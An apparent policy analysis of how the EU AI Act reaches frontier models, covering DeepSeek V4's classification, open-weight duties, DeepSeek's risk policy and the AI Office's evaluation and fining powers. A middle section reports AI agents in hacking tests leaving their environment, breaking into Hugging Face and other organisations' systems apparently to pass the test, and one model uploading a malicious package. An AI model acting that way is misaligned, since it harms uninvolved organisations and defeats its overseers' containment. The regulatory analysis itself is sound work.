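In the months before V4's release, DT Next reported, Anthropic and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of unfairly piggybacking on their technology through distillation. Suspicions date from DeepSeek's first success. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, saw several signs that DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms of service, though it said only that DeepSeek "may have" distilled OpenAI's models improperly. It also reported that the US Department of Commerce was investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries. DeepSeek said it had used the H800, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. Anthropic and OpenAI are DeepSeek's competitors, and these suspicions are not proof. But the doubts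 about chips are a further reason for the Commission not to rely on DeepSeek's own account of its compute.

China's replies have been less specific than the accusations. In an account of its training methods that predates V4, DeepSeek states that it strictly complies with the law on intellectual property and trade secrets. It says its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for the later stage of training, "manually or automatically", and that a small portion of them may be based on user input. DeepSeek neither mentions nor rules out using another company's model. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Craintes sur l'IA* that Beijing accused Anthropic of spreading alarm to push Chinese companies out of the AI race. That accusation responds to American warnings about AI in general and does not address the distillation claim.

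The Commission would not need to settle who is right in order to classify the model. The Act does not prohibit distillation, and the benchmark criterion concerns what a model can do, however it learned to do it. But a developer that mainly imitates a stronger model will tend to stay somewhat behind it, which makes classification harder because the Act's standard is the level of the leading models.

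Some Chinese models may no longer be behind the frontier. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported that within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a closely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, which is programming what users see on a screen. One leaderboard hardly proves that a model matches the frontier in general, but the Commission could reasonably start there. It would also have other candidates. In *Red Lines* (2026), CNAS, an American think tank that regards these systems as a threat to US national security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models.

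### What designation would change for an open-weight model

DeepSeek releases its weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The Act exempts providers of such models from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office and preparing information for companies that build on the model, as long as they also publish the architecture and information on use. Designation would end both exemptions, along with the one from appointing an EU representative. Arab48 noted that providers of open-source models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data even without designation.

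The documentation would fill many of the gaps in the table above. It has to cover the training data and its sources, the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. If DeepSeek had trained on another company's outputs, accurate and complete documentation would show it. The documentation would be available to the AI Office but not to the public, though European companies that build on V4 would gain a right to information about its capabilities and limits.

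Designation would also bring systemic-risk duties, some of which are ill-suited to a model that anyone can copy. Protecting weights against theft achieves little once they are published, and a provider cannot monitor how people use copies on their own computers. The duties would have most effect on DeepSeek's next release, which the company would have to test before publishing the weights.

The Commission can demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. DeepSeek might respond by removing V4 from its own service and download pages in Europe, but a bank in Frankfurt that had saved the files could keep running them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered after its release could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn,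 but copies still circulate widely. The article added that users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

### Who in the EU would answer for the copies

The bank has duties under the Act as a user of AI systems, but not as the provider of the model. Others in Europe may have the provider's duties, depending on what they have done with the weights.

A cloud company that hosts V4 and rents out access is probably not its provider, because it neither developed the model nor had someone develop it. The Act's definitions of importer and distributor do not cover the company either, since they apply to AI systems, not models. A firm that turns V4 into a chatbot or a recruitment tool becomes the provider of that AI system and takes on any duties that apply to it, but does not have to assess the systemic risks of V4 itself.

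A company that modifies V4 becomes the provider of the modified model only if it exceeds the one-third limit. If V4 were classified as posing systemic risk, the fallback limit for a company that could not determine V4's original training compute would be roughly the compute used in V3's main training run. Very few European companies would use that much compute to adapt a free model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so a company could publish a version of V4 without safeguards, arguably the most dangerous change it could make, and remain far below the limit.

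It may also be hard to tell whose model is in a product. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reported that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3. If Rakuten had offered the model in the EU, the Commission would have had to find out how much training Rakuten had added to determine which company was the provider.

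Like an American developer, DeepSeek could try to pass the provider's role to others by clearly excluding the EU market. But the MIT License contains no territorial limits, so it is unclear how DeepSeek could do this while keeping that licence.

DeepSeek would therefore remain responsible for the model, while whoever runs a copy controls it in practice. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) concluded that Concordia's findings about the model's fragile safeguards also matter to companies that host it themselves. These companies cannot count on DeepSeek to block misuse on their servers, and they may still be liable for the harm under data-protection and product-liability law.

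### DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026

DeepSeek used to publish little about safety. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited an insider who said the company had tested its models for these risks, and noted that Chinese companies did not publish such results. Three months later, Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the documentation for V3.2. Concordia's assessment of November 2026 was a marked change, and on 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of a policy for managing "systemic risks".

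The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones and assigns a level. IThome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the conditions:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
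| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the model as a service and publish the weights |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict mitigation and explicit approval; before publishing weights, tests without guardrails and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis against red lines; no publication of weights unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient safety margin and has recorded it internally |

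DeepSeek assesses the publication of weights separately from its own website and API. The company acknowledges that it has less control over a model after publishing the weights, and that the guardrails on its servers do not come with them, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. It therefore tests every model it plans to open in all four areas without those guardrails. An ethics committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal and other teams must approve the publication of weights at L2 or above. Outside experts may attend when needed. If DeepSeek judges the risk unacceptable, it will not release the weights.

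The levels depend on what other developers have released. Once another developer publishes stronger weights, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 becomes L1 and needs fewer checks, although it is no less dangerous. One argument for this is that a model weaker than one already available for download gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The weakness is that each stronger release loosens the requirements for other developers. 刘 doubted whether companies would strictly carry out commitments of this kind when safety conflicted with commercial interests.

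L3 closely resembles the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. If DeepSeek ranked a model L3 for cyberattacks, it would have concluded that the model matched the world's leaders in that field, which would be very strong evidence for the Commission. Under the policy, however, DeepSeek keeps that record internal. A model at L3 in one area could also be at L1 in the other three, while the EU classifies the model as a whole.

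The four areas also largely match the risks that the EU's Code of Practice singles out: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek's list omits radiological and nuclear risks. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission's description of the systemic-risk duties also includes threats to fundamental rights, which the Chinese policy does not list.

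The overlap doesn't prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy for EU regulators, because these categories are common in the industry. A developer's 2025 framework on the website of METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same four as the Code. TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quoted DeepSeek describing the policy as an internal framework, and the Chinese reports do not connect it with EU law. If the Commission designated V4, DeepSeek could offer the policy as part of its evidence of compliance, but it would still have to give the Office documentation and incident reports, whatever its own committee had decided.

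### Asking for a reassessment

Under Article 52(5), a designated provider can ask the Commission to reassess its model no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission has to take the request into account, but it may decide not to reassess the model. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. For example, if the Commission designated a model on 1 February 2027, the provider could first ask on 1 August. If the Commission confirmed the designation on 1 October, the provider could not ask again until 1 April 2028.

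A request for reassessment must give new reasons, so a provider that thinks the Commission misread the benchmarks in the first place would have to go to the EU courts. The most likely new reason is that other models have improved, since a model that rivalled the leaders in February may be well behind them by August. That argument works against a designation based on capabilities, but it would do little against one based on reach, because a cheap open-weight model can gain business users long after better models have appeared.

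Six months is also a long time for DeepSeek, which went from the V4 preview to V4.1 Flash in about that time, so it might have little interest in having an old model's designation lifted. If its newer versions came from the same pre-training run, it would have more reason to ask, because the Commission would treat them as the same model and the designation would cover them too.

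## The Hugging Face breach: are unreleased models covered?

European customers can already use the models discussed so far, but developers also run models internally, often for months, before releasing them. In July 2026, one of these internal tests ended with a break-in at another company. The Commission has since sent formal questions about such incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents.

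### The incidents

On 9 July OpenAI started an internal test of how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents (AI systems that carry out long series of steps on their own) were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that they reached the open internet and then the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that more than 700 agents took part, all based on two OpenAI models.

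Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which it did not name. According to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*, the company said the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that worked with it on the tests. Anthropic added that Claude had neither escaped nor deliberately tried to. Three versions of Claude were involved, among them Mythos 5, which only a limited number of partners could use. By September, the company reported that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests.

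The two companies' accounts differ on a point that matters legally. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, while Anthropic says its models stayed in an environment that someone had connected to the internet by mistake.

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that on 31 July an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later.

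In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations, according to Punto Informatico. The agents had attacked European, Australian and American websites as well as companies.

### The exclusion for research and testing

Lawyers who think the Act does not apply rely on Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they go on the market or into service. Evaluating an unreleased model's hacking skills is testing in the ordinary sense of the word. The recital on general-purpose models, under which providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market, supports this reading.

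The European Commission's website also supports the lawyers' view. Its *Scope and objectives* states that research, development and prototyping before a system or model is released are "not subject to this regulation".

Some politicians who want stricter rules agree with the lawyers. *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report in La Gazette France, quoted four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a chief architect of the law. They said that the Act covers neither research and development nor testing, and that this leaves Europeans at the mercy of dangerous experiments. Benifei's statement, made two years later, does not bind a court, but he had no obvious reason to understate the reach of a law he helped write.

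### The Commission's reading

A Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, which Punto Informatico reproduced. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, went slightly further, telling AFP that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. He gave cyberattacks as an example. Virkkunen made the broadest claim. According to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*, she told Reuters that the Act covers these models' whole life cycle.

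The officials did not cite an article in these statements, but several passages could support them. The most obvious, an exception in Article 2(8) itself that keeps testing in real-world conditions subject to the Act, fits the incidents badly. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition covers systems, not models, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a trial site. Anthropic's tests did take place on a live network, but only by accident.

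Article 55 is more promising, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks that include those stemming from a model's development, and a recital calls for measures throughout the model's life cycle. If the Act never applied before release, a reference to development would seem pointless. The lawyers reply that developers continue to train and modify models after release, so the reference would still serve a purpose even if the duty began on the first day of sale.

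The Commission could also argue that a break-in is not a testing activity, so the exclusion protects the evaluation OpenAI designed but not what the agents did to a company that had never agreed to take part. This argument is probably the closest to what the official had in mind. It has some appeal, because the exclusion is meant to leave researchers free to experiment, and breaking into other people's servers does not seem to serve that purpose.

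Even if a court accepted this and found that the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would still need a rule that brings the incident within the Act. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and an agent that enters a server is not a model that a company has supplied to a customer. The official's words about affecting the EU market resemble the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on that market, but the definition does not extend the Act to everyone who causes such a risk. In competition law, EU courts have accepted that EU rules can cover foreign conduct because of its foreseeable effects in Europe, but no court has yet applied that reasoning to the AI Act.

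Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has argued that the Act may start to apply when a company deploys a system internally, or when people in the EU use what that system produces. This argument would help the Commission if the agents had been doing ordinary work for OpenAI's staff. But Apollo reads the exclusion as covering activities before any deployment, which would seem to include an evaluation.

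### Which model was it?

The Commission's best argument may depend on whether the model tested in each incident was already on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes only activity before that point, so it does not cover a company retesting a model that Europeans can already buy. The Commission's guidelines treat a large pre-training run and all later training on top of it as a single model, so an unreleased version can belong to a model that has been on sale for months.

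Both companies have many models on the market. If OpenAI's agents ran on a further-trained version of one of these models, the Commission could apply the systemic-risk duties without relying on a theory about escapes. OpenAI could object that the guidelines do not bind the courts, or that the agents' model came from a new pre-training run. The table compares the two readings.

| What the company was testing | What happened | The lawyers' reading | The Commission's reading |
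|---|---|---|---|
| A new model, never released | The test stayed contained | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| A new model, never released | It broke into a system, with no effect in the EU | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| A new model, never released | It broke into a system, with effects in the EU | Outside the Act | Within the Act |
| An unreleased version of a model on the EU market | Either outcome | Depends on whether the version counts as the same model | Within the Act, under the guidelines |
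| A model on the EU market | Either outcome | Within the Act | Within the Act |

Based on the text, the lawyers have the stronger argument when a model is entirely new, but the Commission does when it is a new version of an existing model. The second situation is likely to be common because developers release new versions so often.

Both readings have awkward results. If the lawyers are right, a company could keep its most capable model in-house indefinitely, test it carelessly, and have no duties under the Act when it damages a European business, though other laws, such as those on hacking, cybersecurity and data protection, would still apply. Under the Commission's reading, coverage depends on luck, because two companies could run the same careless test and only the one whose agents got out would come under the Act. By then it would be too late for the duties that matter most, such as assessing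 the risk and securing the test environment, and the company could do little except report the incident and limit the damage.

The Code of Practice partly closes this gap for signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because its safety commitments begin before a model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But the Code is voluntary, so the Commission would have to connect a broken commitment to a duty in the Act before it could fine anyone.

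The systemic-risk duties had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Either company could argue that the Commission may not punish it for conduct that ended before August. The Commission could answer that the duties already applied, or focus on what the companies have done since, including how fully they have reported the incidents.

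### How a request for information works

The Commission can request information without first settling whether the Act covers unreleased models. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe and must protect them against theft and misuse, so how they contain models during tests is relevant to their compliance even if the Act doesn't cover the tests themselves.

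A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq described the first requests as a preliminary tool that comes before formal proceedings. The Commission can send one without suspecting a breach.

EU law often distinguishes a simple request for information from a request by decision. In competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a wrong or misleading answer. A decision requires it to answer completely. Mondaq describes the same two forms for the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, which the 2026 amendment expanded. It doesn't mention this distinction for models, and describes fines for ignoring a request as well as for answering it badly.

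The first letters were nevertheless titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The title leaves some doubt about what would happen to a company that ignored the letter. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, and it doesn't exempt simple ones. If the Commission follows its practice in competition law, it would probably send a formal decision before fining a company for not replying. Hardwareluxx noted in October that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public.

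The maximum fine for model providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum of €35 million or 7% that press reports gave in the summer is for banned uses of AI.

### The requests from August to December

Reports differ on whether the first requests were sent on 24 or 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because MLex covered the requests on 26 August. A Commission spokesman said that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

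Mätzler reported that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have formed a view about which companies have such models, although it has not published a list.

Virkkunen described the safety questions in the August letters on 9 October, when she opened a special meeting of the scientific panel about loss-of-control incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and how companies monitor people's use of the models. So the letters had already touched on containment, although they were not limited to the summer's incidents.

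On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation over the attacks. It reported that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Virkkunen, speaking in Dublin the same day, confirmed that the Office had sent requests but did not name the recipients. That month, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quoted her as saying that the companies' warnings about their own technology might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

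Virkkunen also said that several Chinese companies had received requests, according to the Bulgarian outlet Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, which supports Arab48's account. The Commission has not named the companies, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek was among them, or whether they had to answer questions about safety or only about their training data.

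On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the earlier requests and that the Office was analysing the replies. They had also reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, their answers could omit incidents even if they disclosed everything they knew.

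In its new questions, the Commission asks how many incidents there were, which of them affected the EU and which models were involved. The models involved could determine whether the exclusion for testing applies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing a Commission spokesperson, reports that the companies must also explain how they have changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices since the incidents, and comment on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

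By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings against either company over the incidents, though press reports have called all this an investigation. Virkkunen used the word more narrowly in Lisbon, saying that requests for information always come first and that the Commission can also open investigations. A request does not mean the Commission has found that its recipient broke the law.

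Campaigners want the Commission to move faster. The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk reported in late November. They asked the Commission to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The summer's incidents support that objection, since the Commission first heard of both from the companies. Benifei told AFP that the Act had anticipated incidents of this kind, but he doubted whether the AI Office had the means to enforce it.

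### Claude Mythos and models that stay out of Europe

A company can also release a model to a few chosen customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. There is no public evidence that the AI Office got access to it. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. Commission spokesman Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had asked for access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative.

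Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen that month to ask that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be able to use such models. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two then spent months negotiating its type and scope. White House restrictions on foreign access to Mythos complicated the negotiations. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported. Neither ENISA nor the British institute got the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to a person familiar with the matter.

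ENISA is a separate agency and does not enforce the Act's rules on models. Its tests can show how well Mythos attacks computer systems, and the Commission may hear the results, but the tests are not an evaluation under Article 92. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* wrongly presented them as an early application of Article 55, which sets out providers' duties and gives regulators no right to run tests. The Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not say whether its new powers had helped.

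In June, Virkkunen said that from August AI companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to their models, Agence Europe reported. Yet five weeks after those powers took effect, the EU still did not have access to Mythos 5.1. The Commission may have chosen not to insist on access, or doubted that it could.

Whether the Commission could have insisted depends on where the chosen customers were. A model can be placed on the EU market without a public launch, and the definition sets no minimum number of customers. Supplying Mythos commercially to a single bank in Milan would therefore probably be enough, and the systemic-risk duties would then apply in full. If all the partners were outside the EU, the Act would give the Commission little basis for insisting. If an American software company used Mythos to find flaws in programs it sells in Europe,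 that would place the repaired programs on the EU market, but not the model.

The Commission might still have two ways to apply the Act to a model that Anthropic withheld from Europe entirely. One is the rule on internal use, which could apply to Mythos if Anthropic's European services depended on it. In a doubtful case, the Commission could cite the recital behind that rule, which states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The other is the Commission's argument about the Hugging Face breach, that a model comes under the Act when it escapes and affects the EU market.

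Both would be hard to use for early access, because the Commission would have to know how Anthropic used the model internally or wait until the model had done damage in Europe. A company that stays out of the EU market therefore avoids most of the Act's duties but loses European customers, while Europeans remain exposed to what its model can do. For example, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was among the models that entered other organisations' systems. According to Clubic, it also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which developers anywhere, including in the EU, can download software.

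## The AI Office's own evaluations and what they can lead to

A request for information gives the Commission a company's own account of its models. The Act also lets the Commission test a model to check that account, and a bad result can lead to anything from private talks to the model's withdrawal from the EU market. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model.

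### When the AI Office may test a model

*Article 92*, published on the European Commission's website, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider is meeting its obligations, if the information it has formally requested is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

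The AI Office can check any general-purpose model for compliance, but it has to ask for information first. It may already have met this condition for OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' replies to its formal requests, which it was analysing in November, should count, because Article 92 refers to information gathered through such requests. The documents they handed over voluntarily, which the Office found insufficient, probably do not count.

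An investigation of systemic risks needs no prior request, but the model must already be in the systemic-risk class. The Office therefore cannot use this ground to find out whether a DeepSeek model belongs there. If it suspected that DeepSeek had trained V4 with more than 10^25 operations and not notified the Commission, it could treat that as a compliance question. If DeepSeek used fewer, it had no duty to notify, and the Office would need other evidence to designate the model. The Office can easily get some of that evidence, since anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Article 92 does not make clear whether such tests would count as a formal evaluation.

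The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before a formal evaluation. It does not need the Board's consent, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's reply. Uuk reported that the Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November and expected the next in early March, so waiting for a regular meeting could take more than three months. The Board can presumably also reply in writing. Another drawback for the Office is that 27 governments learn that a test is coming, and one of them may want to protect the company.

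### What the testers can see

The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

To get access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision that lists the technical means, the components it wants and the deadline. It can ask for as much access as the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation does not treat even that as the limit. The forms of access it mentions would allow quite different tests:

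| Access to | What the testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| The API | Send the model questions and tasks, as a customer does |
| Internal versions | Test the model without the filters that customers encounter |
| Source code | Check how the safeguards and the monitoring work |
| Weights | Run the model on other machines, study its internal workings, and see how easily further training removes its refusals |
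| Hosting infrastructure | Check the protection against theft and misuse |
| The running system's state | Change what the model has in its memory partway through a task and observe the effect |

The provider may not impose technical limits that materially obstruct the evaluation, and the decision can set a minimum speed. Speed matters for tests of agents, which may take thousands of steps to complete one task, so a provider that throttled the connection could stretch a week's testing into months.

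The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A company that could read the testers' questions would learn which weaknesses the Office suspected, and could train the next version to pass. But Hugging Face used logs to reconstruct the July break-in. If a Commission test of a model's hacking skills went wrong, the provider might have no record of it, so the testers would need to keep good records of their own.

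The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection is grounds for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

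The independence rule will probably be hard to satisfy, because the few firms with the necessary experience include those that frontier developers hire to test their models, as Anthropic hired Irregular. The regulation treats a recent contract as a factor to consider, so the Commission could still appoint such a firm. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff.

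### From a bad result to withdrawal

Before it asks for access, the Office may invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests and safeguards. It may do so again before it requests changes. The talks are optional both times. What the Commission can do next, and what it needs in order to do it, varies a good deal:

| Step | What the Commission needs | What the provider can do |
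|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | An offer from the provider of a systemic-risk model during the dialogue | Choose what to offer |
| Request to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Respond first, normally with at least 10 working days to do so |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A judgement that the step is "necessary and appropriate" | Respond first, normally with at least 10 working days to do so |
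| Interim measures | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a provisional finding of infringement | Respond afterwards, if there was no time before |
| Fine | A finding that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | See the file and answer preliminary findings, with at least 21 days to do so |

Commitments from providers are likely to be the usual outcome. If an evaluation found that a model could plan a cyberattack with little human help, the provider might offer to restrict the relevant functions to vetted customers and have an outside auditor check the restriction every six months. Under *Article 93*, on the European Commission's website, the Commission could make that offer binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action. Christoph compared this to EU competition law, in which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without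 a finding that they broke the law. He warned that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the Office was reluctant to confront them.

The Commission is likely to reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments. It can also do so if it relied on misleading information or if the model's risks change significantly.

If talks fail or are skipped, the Commission can request measures from a provider and fine one that does not comply. A request to reduce a systemic risk has to rest on an evaluation under Article 92, so the Commission could not base one solely on the break-in at Hugging Face or on Concordia's tests of DeepSeek.

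Article 93 does not attach the same condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, even though those measures would hurt the provider far more. The Commission could therefore argue that it may take them on other evidence, such as an incident report. A provider would reply that EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission cannot need less evidence to remove a model than to ask for a better filter. The provider's argument seems stronger, and the Commission would be wise to run an evaluation before taking either kind of measure.

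Another gap is that Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. If an evaluation showed that a provider's incident reporting was poor, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but might struggle to find a legal basis for requesting better reporting.

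Withdrawal would work quickly against a model offered through an API, because the provider can cut off its European customers in a day. Any product those customers had built on the model would also stop working. Some of the customers might be hospitals or banks, so the Commission would have to weigh the harm from a sudden withdrawal against the risk it wanted to remove.

### Interim measures and the right to be heard

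The Commission's quickest tool is interim measures, which the implementing regulation lets it order before opening any proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include preventing a provider from offering a model on the market. The Commission needs to find only that the rules appear, on first examination, to have been broken (a prima facie finding of infringement), and it does not need to have evaluated the model.

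This power would suit an emergency like the one in July, if the Act covered such an emergency, but it is open to challenge. The Act asks the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations, and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider under an interim ban could argue that the Commission had used these procedural rules to give itself a power that Parliament and the member states never granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how it does so urgently. The Act's list of conduct that can lead to a fine also doesn't mention interim measures, so the Commission might have to fine a provider that disobeyed one for the underlying infringement instead.

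*Article 94*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, sets out providers' procedural rights by applying Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, with the necessary adjustments. An authority that takes a measure under Article 18 must state the exact grounds and inform the company without delay of the remedies available and their deadlines. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. For example, if the Commission told a provider on Monday 1 March 2027 that it intended to restrict its model, the provider would have until at least Monday 15 March to respond.

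### How large a fine could be

*Article 101*, on the European Commission's website, caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. A smaller company could face a heavier fine relative to its size. If its turnover were €100 million, the cap would be €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The "preceding" year is presumably the one before the Commission's decision, as in competition cases. That would matter for AI developers, whose revenue can multiply in a year. If the first company's turnover had tripled to €60 billion in that year, the cap would be €1.8 billion, even for conduct from when the company was smaller.

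The same ceiling applies whether a company breaks the rules, refuses access for an evaluation, fails to answer a request properly or fails to carry out a measure. Christoph gave a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no such ceiling. For the €20 billion company, the maximum is therefore €600 million rather than €200 million. Even that may not deter a company that expects a test to reveal a serious breach, because it would face the same maximum for keeping the testers out, unless the Commission fined it separately for the refusal and the breach.

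When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made. Before imposing one, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the Commission's documents without redactions, but they are not allowed to tell the company what they learn. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

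The Commission can wait for better evidence because it has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. If the Act covered OpenAI's July test, the November questions would have extended the deadline to November 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036 at the latest.

Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests that fines on model providers will be slow to come. The act's risk-management duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Christoph noted that the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reported that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess its risks properly,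 and later accepted the company's plan to correct this. Temu's failing is closer to a breach of Article 55 than most cases under the Digital Services Act are. Fines under that act can reach 6% of turnover, twice the limit for model providers.

### Nothing published on a named model

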